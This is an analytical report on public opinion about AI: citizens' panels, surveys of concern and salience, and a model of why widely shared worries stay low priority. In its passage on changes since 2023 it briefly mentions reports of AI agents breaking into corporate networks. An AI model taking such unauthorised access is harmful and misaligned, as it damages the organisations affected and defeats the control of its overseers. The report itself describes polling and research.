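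The resulting list, or "constitution", shared roughly half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written for its own models. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. The exercise did not measure whether people changed their views, and it gave the model no guidance on resolving conflicts between principles, which is often difficult.

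*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* discusses an objection from the philosopher Cristina Lafont that applies to all of these panels. If deliberation changes the members' minds, their views no longer match the public's, and people who did not take part may disagree with the result. One answer is to treat the panel's conclusions as advice. In several elections starting in 2010, Oregon included a page written by a citizens' panel in the pamphlet it sends to voters. Voters could use that page much as the Californians in Lupia's study used the insurance industry's position, except that the panel's members had no money at stake.

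### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people went to a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments that colleagues had suggested, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and could match the two sets of answers for 89 people.

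Before the event, 93 percent of the 89 people agreed that lowering the chance of human extinction by AI should rank with preventing pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Afterward, 96 percent did, a net change of about two people. Because overall agreement had so little room to rise, the share who strongly agreed is more informative, and it went from 73 to 85 percent. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

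Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, though these numbers are too small to mean much. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers. The hour may have helped them understand the subject, or it may have made them overconfident.

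This was a very unusual audience that had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the same statement about global priority. People who already take a danger seriously may be easier to persuade further, and skeptics mostly stayed away. The study had no control group, half of the audience is missing from the matched results, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, who was also one of the two researchers. The result shows that one event can shift an interested audience for at least a few minutes, but not how the same hour would affect Marta or whether anyone still held the new opinion in April.

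People became more favorable toward AI after the Meta forum and the Swiss assembly, but more worried after the Harvard event. The Meta forum dealt mainly with everyday chatbots, an AI research center organized the Swiss assembly, and Soares spoke about extinction at Harvard. All three events made some effort at balance, but people's informed opinions evidently depend on what the information is about and probably on who presents it. An organizer could measure these effects by drawing one sample by lot and giving random halves different briefings.

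### Whether anyone acted on the results

Developers have used some of what the public told them, mostly for small changes to how chatbots behave. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and credited the public-input experiment. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that Anthropic's much longer constitution of January 2026 neither mentions the experiment nor uses any of its lessons. The second claim is hard to prove, since a company can use an idea without citing it. But Abiri, a law professor, is mainly concerned that the company still decides what the document says.

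In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed with a model's interpretation of OpenAI's written rules about 80 percent of the time. Where people disagreed with the rules, the company adopted some changes, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. Participants judged individual answers without discussing them or weighing one principle against another.

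Meta's most visible response to its forum was to hold more forums. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, promised another one covering several more countries, and Meta and Stanford held one on AI agents that October. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what the 503 participants wanted but names no product that changed as a result. Companies may have made changes without announcing them. They also choose the questions, and they have been far more willing to ask how a chatbot should talk than whether to build a more powerful one.

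Governments have a mixed record of acting on what citizens' panels recommend. The British juries had a traceable effect, because in 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance advising organizations to fit their explanations to the setting, as the jurors had recommended. The Belgian panel came too late to have much influence on the European Union's AI Act, since negotiators had reached a political agreement in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend. In Colorado, a policy working group that included business agreed on changes to the state's AI law in March 2026, five months after a citizens' panel there. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* quotes the head of the state chamber of commerce on finding agreement among "divergent groups". Organized interests usually settle laws this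 way, so the agreement is not evidence that the panel had an effect.

A permanent panel might at least avoid Belgium's timing problem. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that an assembly recommended that the British government set one up. The assembly's members were stakeholders, people with a professional or organizational interest in AI, not a sample of the public.

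## Where AI ranks among the public's concerns

Between August and November 2026, American pollsters published figures for public concern about AI that ranged from 1 percent to 84 percent. The figures differed mainly because the pollsters asked different kinds of questions. Some asked people to name a problem unprompted, some asked them to rate AI or pick from a list, and some asked whether they agreed with a statement about it.

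### How pollsters ask

Gallup's most-important-problem question is the one on which AI is least likely to rank high. Interviewers phone a random sample of adults and ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" They offer no list, so respondents name only issues that come to mind and seem worth mentioning. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1 percent of Americans named the advancement of computers or technology, the category closest to AI. Thirty percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living, 11 percent the economy in general and 10 percent immigration.

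Many more people call AI important when surveys ask them to rate each issue separately, because they can give several issues the same rating. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the congressional elections. AI came eleventh, with 44 percent calling it very important, compared with 84 percent for the economy. It was one point behind gun policy and one point ahead of the size of the federal government. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important.

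The wording of the answer options also affects the results. In a Gallup phone poll of October 1 to 19, summarized in UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, 50 percent of registered voters called healthcare "extremely important" to their vote and 29 percent said the same of climate change. Pew counted "very important" answers and got 68 percent for healthcare and 41 percent for climate change. If Pew had offered "extremely important" as an answer for AI, the result would probably have been well below 44 percent.

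Other pollsters make people choose one issue. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that in an October 2025 poll, 40 percent of Americans said the cost of living would be the biggest factor in their vote, 28 percent said protecting democracy, 14 percent immigration and 9 percent crime. That leaves 9 percent for all other answers combined. An issue that 44 percent of voters consider very important can easily get 1 or 2 percent on such a question, and an issue the pollster doesn't list gets nothing.

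Issues much older than AI show the same pattern. In April 2026, 64 percent of adults rated the federal budget deficit a very big problem, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026). In October, when a different pollster asked voters to pick their top three issues from a list of 21, only 13 percent included the national debt and government spending (Rowland, *Poll*, 2026). In Gallup's open question, 2 percent of respondents named the deficit or the debt in both April and September. The drop from 44 percent to 1 percent for AI therefore does not show that people are less sincere about AI than about other issues.

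Some poll questions ask about AI without comparing it with other issues. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 2026, 62 percent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Eighty-four percent saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60 percent said the same of illegal immigration. Yet when Gallup asked for the country's main problem, ten times as many people named immigration as named technology. The Reuters/Ipsos questions measured concern, and a voter can agree with both statements about AI while thinking more about other issues, such as gas prices.

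The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asked about AI in both ways that October. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported. But only about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with about eight in ten for lowering living costs and seven in ten for ending the war with Iran, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. Asking about a "high priority" reminds people that Congress has other work. Some may also want human control of AI but not trust Congress to ensure it, since about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI.

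The table shows the main American results, with figures for the economy or the cost of living where the same poll covered either. The last row is the exit poll from the November elections.

| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | Task | AI | Economy or cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Adults | Name the country's most important problem | 1% (computers and technology) | 13% cost of living, 11% economy in general |
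| Pew Research Center, September 28 to October 4 | Registered voters | Rate each issue's importance to their vote | 44% very important | 84% |
| AP-NORC, October | Registered voters | Rate goals for the next Congress | About 40% high priority for AI laws | About 80% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Registered voters | Give a view on a statement about AI | 62% could get out of control | Not comparable |
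| Exit poll, November | Voters | Rate a factor in their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major (AI data centers) | Nearly 90% crucial or major |

### One hundred voters

All of these results could come from the same 100 American voters. Suppose they stand in a line, with the one who cares most about AI at the front.

Only 1% of people mention AI when Gallup calls. But 44% call AI very important to their vote, and 40% want AI laws to be a high priority for Congress. AI data centers were at least a major factor in their vote for 56%, including 23% who say they were crucial. More people, 62%, think AI could get out of control, and 84% think it threatens American workers.

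Marta, the school-bus driver from Ohio, is 42nd. Her opinions stay the same from one survey to the next. When Gallup asks her for the country's most important problem, she talks about her county's hospital and her rent, and the interviewer records healthcare and the cost of living. She tells Pew that AI is very important to her vote, along with the economy, healthcare and five other issues. She agrees with the Reuters/Ipsos statement about losing control. She does not rate AI laws as a high priority for Congress, because she would rather it dealt with hospitals. Leaving the polling station, she says data centers were a major factor in her vote and living costs a crucial one.

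The man in 60th place also thinks AI could get out of control, but he calls the issue "somewhat important" and bases his vote on immigration. The woman in 75th place expects AI to take jobs and considers the other fears about it science fiction. A pollster who reported only the 62 percent would count the man as alarmed about AI, while one who reported only the 1 percent would leave out him, Marta and nearly everyone else.

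Real voters would not line up so neatly. A voter might call data centers crucial because one is being built behind her house, yet have no fear of AI taking control. The polls also sampled slightly different populations, and some of the differences between their results are due to chance. But voters could produce the whole table without any of them contradicting themselves, so the results are not evidence that the public is confused.

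### What Gallup's 1 percent contains

Gallup lets people name more than one problem, and the September answers add up to 133 percent, or about four answers for every three people. That makes the result for AI look weaker, because 99 percent of Americans did not mention technology even though they could give several answers.

Some worries about AI probably end up in other categories. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. If he gave Gallup the same answer, it could reasonably be counted under either technology or unemployment. But this would make little difference to the totals, since unemployment and jobs drew only 2 percent in August and 1 percent in September. Even if all of those people had been thinking about AI, the two categories combined would have reached only about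 3 percent in August and 2 percent in September.

Concern about AI is harder to rule out in the larger categories. A voter angry that Washington has not regulated AI might just say "the government" and be counted among the 30 percent who named bad leadership. Anyone with access to the original answers could settle this by counting how many mention AI.

The figure for technology was also 1 percent in August. From January to July, it had been under 0.5 percent in every month except April (Gallup, 2026). The change could be the start of a rise or a result of rounding. Gallup interviewed 1,200 people in July. In a sample of that size, 6 to about 18 people round to 1 percent, so two or three extra answers could change the published figure.

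A score of 1 percent is also not very unusual. In September, crime, abortion, education, national security and the environment each drew 1 percent, and guns drew less than 0.5 percent. Large organizations have campaigned on most of these issues for decades. When nearly a third of the public names the government and another third names something economic, little is left for other issues.

### The November exit poll

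The exit poll is the only one of these surveys limited to people who voted. The research firm SSRS ran it for a group of American media outlets, including major television networks and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. Twenty-three percent of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor, according to NBC News figures cited in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

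AI data centers were a major factor for 56 percent of voters in the 2026 elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share at over half, but reports that data centers were not the most crucial issue. Nearly nine in ten voters said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, and CBS News (2026) reports a similar share for government corruption. When exit pollsters asked voters to choose the single most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

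The 56 percent figure is not a reliable measure of concern about AI, because the survey item was about AI data centers, and a voter can care about the building without caring about the technology inside it, or the reverse. Voters who called the issue crucial may have been thinking of their electricity bills, their well water, their jobs or human extinction.

An August survey of 1,000 American adults suggests that people oppose data centers more often for local reasons than because they distrust AI. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned damage to the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs, while 13 percent expressed distrust of AI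 or the industry.

Opinions about AI and data centers are still related. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose a data center nearby, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Some people may object to data centers' water use partly because they dislike AI. Even so, AI itself was probably crucial to well under 23 percent of voters. A future exit poll could test this by asking half its sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "data centers".

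### Changes since 2023

General worry about AI jumped in 2023 and has barely changed since. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and it was 52 percent again in the most recent survey. In October 2026, 62 percent of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control, about the same as in August 2025, even though there had been reports of AI agents breaking into corporate networks and several company leaders had called for a slowdown between the two polls.

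In July 2026, 63 percent of voters were more concerned than excited, 14 percent were more excited and 22 percent were neither, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). The 63 percent is higher than Pew's figure, but it is not evidence of a rise, and the two series should not be charted together, because the polls offer different middle options. Pew's is "equally concerned and excited", which suits people with mixed feelings. Emerson's was "neither", so voters who felt some of both had to pick a side.

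Opinions on particular uses of AI have changed faster. In Emerson's polls, opposition to data centers rose from 42 percent in December 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026, while support fell from 33 to 27 percent. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of voters who said the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49 percent in August 2025 to 57 percent in October 2026. Fear of losing one's own job to technology has also grown. People may therefore be finding more specific things to object to, even though the overall figure has stayed steady.

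### Party, age and education

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, though the gap is smaller than on many other issues. In the Pew survey, 54 percent of voters who supported Democratic candidates for Congress called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 percent of those who supported Republicans. That 20-point gap compares with 51 points on climate and environmental policy. AI ranked ninth of the 16 issues among Democratic supporters and twelfth among Republican supporters.

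Much of that 20-point gap probably has little to do with AI. On average, Democratic supporters called about nine of the 16 issues very important, and Republican supporters about seven. The median gap across issues was 15 points in the same direction. Gallup's October ratings showed the same tendency. The party out of power had more reasons to be upset in 2026, and Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026) reports that Democratic supporters were 17 points more likely than Republican supporters to be extremely motivated to vote.

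Such partisan gaps can shift considerably when the presidency changes parties, as the gap on the budget deficit did. In May 2024, under President Biden, 35 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans called the deficit a very big problem. By April 2026, under President Trump, 66 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans did. Trump has strongly supported AI and data centers, which gives Democrats a reason to dislike them and Republicans a reason to withhold criticism. A Democratic president who took the same position might narrow or reverse the gap on AI.

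The parties differ mainly in degree on what to do about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. They are a little more divided over data centers. In the Pew survey, 75 percent of Democratic supporters disliked political leaders who backed building data centers nearby, and 5 percent liked such leaders for it. Among Republican supporters, 44 percent disliked these leaders, 14 percent liked them, and 42 percent did not mind either way.

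AP-NORC found more concern about AI among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over, which matches what Pew found about AI's expected effect on society. But in a 2025 Gallup study, about a third of young Americans named the economy or the cost of living as the country's main problem, compared with 13 percent of people aged 55 and over, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026). Young adults may therefore worry about AI more than older people do and still be no more likely to name it as the main problem.

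Figures by education are scarcer, and the clearest ones are about data centers. In Emerson's July poll, 79 percent of voters with postgraduate degrees and 72 percent of those with college degrees opposed data centers, compared with 37 percent of those with a high school degree. Since December, opposition had grown by 27, 25 and 9 points in the three groups. More educated voters may follow the news more closely or feel more exposed to AI at work. They also lean Democratic, so party probably explains part of the gap, but Emerson's percentages do not separate the effects of party and education.

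### Other countries

The broadest comparison comes from a Gallup study that asked people in 107 countries an open question about their country's most important problem. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each country between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) sorts the answers into 12 broad categories. The economy was the most common answer in 71 countries, and a global median of 23 percent named it. The median was 10 percent for work and employment, 8 percent for politics and government, and 7 percent for safety and security.

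AI is not among these leading themes, although some worries about it could have been counted under "work", as they could in the American poll. The interviews also took place before the AI news of 2026. About a third of Americans named politics and government, making the United States one of only nine countries where that category came first. In Ireland, 57 percent named the economy or affordability, about as many as in Nigeria or Zambia. AI campaigners therefore compete mainly with anger at the government in the United States and with concern about rents and prices in Ireland.

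Levels of concern about AI are easier to compare across countries than AI's rank among other issues. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was 50 percent in the United States and 16 percent in South Korea. Good figures on how AI ranks against other issues in Britain, the European Union, China or India are hard to find. The American results are a poor guide to rankings elsewhere, because people in a country with fewer other problems can worry less about AI than Americans do and still rank it higher.

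## Why a widely shared worry can stay a low priority

Many people worry about climate change without making it their top priority, and the same is true of advanced AI. Pollsters have asked about climate change every year for a long time, so researchers know more about this pattern for climate than for AI.

### The climate gap

*Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (Yoon and Yang, 2026) compared American survey answers from 2007 to 2024. About 60 percent of adults told Gallup that they worried about global warming. Only about 35 percent told Pew that dealing with it should be a top priority for the president and Congress, while about 75 percent said so of strengthening the economy. In years when the economy's share rose, the climate share usually fell, and the correlation between the yearly changes was −0.77. Pew lets people call any number of issues a top priority,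 so people did not have to drop one issue to choose another. But a recession could produce the same pattern by making jobs look urgent and other issues less so.

Part of the gap comes from how Yoon and Yang count worry. Their 60 percent includes people who worry "a fair amount" as well as those who worry "a great deal". In March 2026, 44 percent of adults worried a great deal and 22 percent worried a fair amount, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The share who worried a great deal was typically in the low to mid 30s from 2009 to 2016 and has been about 40 percent or more since then. That share is fairly close to the 35 percent who call climate change a top priority. The economy's 40-point lead over climate change is harder to explain.

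### Two groups and two issues

Yoon and Yang's explanation starts with how people learn that a problem is serious. Marta knows that her rent has gone up because she pays it. She cannot check the world's temperature that way, so she may go by how worried the people around her seem. Yoon and Yang argue that people rely on this kind of social learning more for some issues than for others.

Their model has two groups of equal size, such as two political parties, and two issues that compete because action on one sets back the other. People learn about issue H largely from each other and about issue L more from experience. For each group and each issue, concern moves toward a target:

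C* = (1 − s) × I + s × f(X)

- C* is the target, the share of the group that would be concerned once opinion settled.
- I is the severity of the issue, from 0 to 1. It equals the share of people who would be concerned if everyone judged from experience alone.
- s is the social weight, from 0 (people use only their own experience) to 1 (they only copy others).
- X is the share of concerned people that a member of the group observes.
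- f is a curve that exaggerates majorities, because people tend to conform.

An earlier version of the work, Yoon and Yang (2025), in *Social Learning and Collective Issue Prioritization*, gives the formula for the curve:

f(X) = X^α / (X^α + (1 − X)^α)

The number α sets how strongly people conform. When α is 3, as in both papers, a 60 percent majority has the influence of a 77 percent majority, and a 40 percent minority has the influence of a 23 percent minority.

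Actual concern, C, takes time to reach its target. In the next equation t is time, and a larger τ (tau) means slower change:

dC/dt = (C* − C) / τ

What people observe depends on whom they listen to. For group 1, it is

X₁ = (C₁ + ρC₂) / (1 + ρ)

where C₁ and C₂ are the levels of concern in the two groups, and ρ (rho) is the influence of an outsider compared with that of a fellow member. At 0 people learn only from their own group, and at 1 they learn equally from both. The equation for group 2 swaps C₁ and C₂.

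Finally, the population compares its average concern about H, written C_H, with its average concern about L, written C_L. The probability that it puts H first is

P = e^(C_H/σ) / (e^(C_H/σ) + e^(C_L/σ))

where e is about 2.718. When σ (sigma) is small, a slight lead in concern nearly guarantees priority. When it is large, the outcome stays closer to even.

### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier with a cruder curve, in which people adopt whichever view makes up more than half of what they observe, so f is either 1 or 0. In this example, both issues have a severity of 0.7. Issue H has a social weight of 0.8 and issue L has a social weight of 0, so concern about L settles at 0.70 in both groups. The groups do not listen to each other, and σ is 0.1.

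Suppose slightly more than half of group 1 and slightly less than half of group 2 start out concerned about H. Members of group 1 see a worried majority, so their concern rises to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94. Members of group 2 see an unworried majority, so their concern falls to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.14. Average concern is 0.54, so most people worry about H, but this is less than 0.70, and H gets priority with a probability of only about 0.17.

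| Case | Group 1 on H | Group 2 on H | Average on H | Concern about L | Chance that H comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 0.7, groups start apart | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Severity 0.7, both start high | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Severity 0.7, both start low | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.70 | Under 0.01 |
| Severity 0.3, groups start apart | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

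The two problems are equally severe in every row, so the differences come from how people learn and where they start. The exact probabilities depend on σ. With Yoon and Yang's value of 0.25, the 0.17 in the top row would be about 0.35, which still leaves H behind. Their baseline case, with social weights of 0.9 and 0.4 and a severity of 0.75, gives H a probability of about 0.22 under their smoother curve.

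Learning across groups can change group 2's priorities, but only if there is enough of it. Once the groups have settled at 0.94 and 0.14, a member of group 2 observes (0.14 + 0.94ρ) / (1 + ρ). This exceeds one half only when ρ is above about 0.82, meaning she gives an outsider's worry more than four-fifths of the weight she gives a friend's. The smoother curve has a lower threshold. In Yoon and Yang's simulation, raising ρ from 0 to 0.2 after the groups had split changed almost nothing, while raising it to 0.5 brought them together. But when ρ was 0.2 from the beginning, H became the majority priority, so at least in the model, preventing a split takes much less contact than repairing one.

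### Problems that grow slowly, and problems that are small

Many dangers get worse gradually, and in the model this delays concern. Suppose nobody is concerned about H at first and its severity climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 60 months. With the crude curve, people who see no worried majority rely only on their own experience, so concern is (1 − s) × I. This has to exceed one half before social learning starts to help. If opinion adjusts quickly, that happens in month 30 with a social weight of 0, in month 38 with 0.2 and in month 50 with 0.4. With a weight of 0.5 or more it never happens, however severe the problem becomes. With Yoon and Yang's smoother curve, concern can still spread at higher social weights, but at 0.9 the population again stays at low concern.

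The two versions of the paper differ on whether a slow start does lasting damage. The 2026 version concludes that gradual growth affects when priority changes but not its final level. In the 2025 version, with a social weight of 0.8, both groups became very concerned when the problem was extreme from the start, but they split permanently when it grew from a moderate level. The results probably differ because the 2026 simulation begins with no concern in either group, while the 2025 one begins with one group slightly above one half and the other slightly below.

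Social learning can also exaggerate a problem. In the last row of the table, both issues have a severity of 0.3, so experience alone would lead only 30 percent of people to worry about either. Conformity raises concern about H to 0.86 in one group, and H gets priority with a probability of 0.83. Someone who thinks AI warnings are overblown could therefore use the model as readily as someone who thinks the public is ignoring them. The model can identify a neglected problem only if there is an independent measure of severity, and there is no universally accepted one for advanced AI.

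### Whether the model fits AI

Yoon and Yang discuss climate change and COVID-19 but do not apply their model to AI. By extrapolation, the model would explain AI's low priority if concern were divided between groups and people learned it mainly from each other.

Climate change clearly meets the condition of partisan division. Since 2017, an average of 69 percent of Democrats have worried about it a great deal, compared with 11 percent of Republicans, and the Republican figure fell to a new low of 6 percent in 2026. AI divides the parties much less. In June 2026, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about it, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). In 2021, Republicans were the more worried party. Parties as deeply split as they are on climate change would not normally switch places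 in five years.

The importance ratings that Pew Research Center collected before the November elections allow a rough check of the model. On average across the 16 issues, 51 percent of voters called an issue very important, and the gap between the two parties' supporters was 23 points. Issues with wider gaps tended to have lower overall ratings, as the model predicts, with a correlation of about −0.4. This is weak evidence, because there are only 16 issues and an issue that nearly everyone rates highly can't have a wide gap. AI's overall rating was below average even though its 20-point gap was slightly narrower than average, so party division is unlikely to be the reason for its low rating.

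AI could become a partisan issue, as climate change is. Among liberal Democrats, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2026, while it fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It hardly changed among moderates in both parties. Data centers may speed up this split. In March, Gallup (2026) found that 56 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans worried a great deal about data centers' environmental impact. If AI did become partisan, the model predicts that more campaigning inside one party could not move it up the national list unless the other party's voters also became worried, through learning across groups or for reasons of their own.

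The condition about learning from others has somewhat better support. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. If people formed this fear mainly by using the software, users and non-users should differ more. But *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a survey analysis of European attitudes, is evidence against this condition, because it found that people's views of AI depended strongly on how useful they found it and how much they engaged with it. Their support for regulation depended largely on whether they thought existing rules went far enough, and less directly on ideology.

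The model also leaves out much of how people hear about AI. It has people copy the majority, with everyone in a group equally influential, whereas warnings about AI come mostly from a small number of researchers and company heads. It also assumes that people who judge from experience are right on average about how severe a problem is. That is plausible for rent, but not for loss of control over AI, which nobody has experienced.

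People may also misjudge how worried others are, which the model does not account for. Gallup found that in rich countries, the number of adults who see climate change as a very serious threat is more than twice the number who believe others see it that way. In the worked example, if members of the worried group noticed only half of one another's concern, they would observe 0.47 instead of 0.94. Because 0.47 is below one half, their own concern would fall to 0.14. Researchers could easily use a survey to find out whether people also underestimate how worried others are about AI.

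### Distance in time

A simpler explanation is that people put off thinking about dangers that seem far away. If so, telling them that the danger is close should raise its priority. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024 (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, UC Merced, 2025). Some participants read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date.

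UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that reading any of its forecasts of disruption from AI made people somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change the policies they wanted. Forecasts with closer dates generally did not make people more worried about job loss, or more favorable to a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry about losing a job by a statistically significant amount, and Menon and Zhang suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption.

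The experiment is fairly good evidence against the idea that people would demand action if they knew how soon AI might arrive. It is weaker evidence about whether people give AI low priority because the danger seems far off, since a person who reads "2026" and does not believe it still thinks the danger is far off. The experiment also dealt with jobs, and people were not asked to rank AI against other problems.

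In *From catastrophic to concrete*, advocates of AI regulation at the Centre for Future Generations and two campaign organizations argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble imagining exponential growth. They recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost work. Those harms do raise concern, but concern about AI is already high, and raising it further would not necessarily make AI a higher priority.

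### A sense of powerlessness

People may also rank a problem low because they think they can't do anything about it. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who fears self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Some Americans gave much the same reason in 1946 for not worrying about the atomic bomb. The few people active against nuclear weapons in the 1980s were unusual in believing that citizens could help prevent a war.

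Climate change is a partial counterexample. In March 2026, 62 percent of Americans thought countries would fail to avoid its worst effects, up nine points from four years earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The share of Democrats who expected the United States and other countries to do too little rose 18 points, to 69 percent. Yet 87 percent of Democrats wanted more federal climate policy, and two-thirds of Democratic voters called the subject very important to their vote. Pessimism about governments evidently does not stop people from ranking a problem highly. Feeling personally powerless may have a different effect, but these polls did not measure it. For AI, the evidence is mostly anecdotes like Theusch's. A better test would be to ask the same people how much influence they think citizens have over AI and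 where they rank it.

### Parties that offer no clear choice

Voters can hardly use an election to express a priority if the parties do not differ on it. In July 2026, 51 percent of American adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). On economic policy, at least seven in ten agreed with one of the parties, with 37 percent choosing the Democrats and 36 percent the Republicans.

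Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked whether parties would gain anything by taking a position on AI. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, and the rest read nothing. All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

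Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points but did not significantly raise willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points. Only about 3 percent of the whole sample actually signed. About two months later, the statements' effects on policy views had disappeared.

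The statements also moved people toward the middle. Optimists responded most to the gloomier messages and pessimists to the hopeful one, and support shifted toward the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties stay quiet, since parties look for issues that divide voters and can't yet tell who will win or lose from AI. The paper's subtitle says that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, which slightly overstates the result, because the pessimistic statement had no clear effect either way. One short text from an invented politician is also a poor substitute for years of competition between real parties, and the survey took place two years before data centers became a campaign issue.

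Battiston and colleagues think AI stays off the agenda because it does not divide people enough, whereas in Yoon and Yang's model an issue loses priority because concern about it is divided. Both could be right at different stages, since a party fight might get AI into speeches and onto ballots but later keep it from becoming a priority for the whole country. Climate change seems to have followed this pattern, as Democratic voters now rate it well above AI and Republican voters rate it near the bottom.

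### Other problems may be worse

People may also rank AI low because they have compared it with other problems and judged those worse. In a 2018 survey by GovAI, a research group on AI governance, Americans assessed 15 global risks. They rated harmful consequences from AI 45 percent likely, level with synthetic biology and below the other 13 risks. Only climate change scored lower for impact. That was years before ChatGPT, and opinions have probably changed. But *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a study of the Swedish public, found that people still considered most transformative AI developments unlikely. Someone who thinks an event is unlikely has a good reason to rank it below a problem that is already happening.

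Many of the competing problems are already happening. Daniller and colleagues found that 49 percent of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, more than the 44 percent who were very concerned about people being unable to find work. But 56 percent were very concerned about gas prices, 54 percent about electricity prices, and large majorities about the cost of healthcare, food and housing. About seven in ten people mentioned an economic issue when they could name up to five priorities for the government in their own words, according to AP-NORC's *2026: The public's priorities and expectations* (2025). The share mentioning their personal finances rose from 31 to 43 percent in a year.

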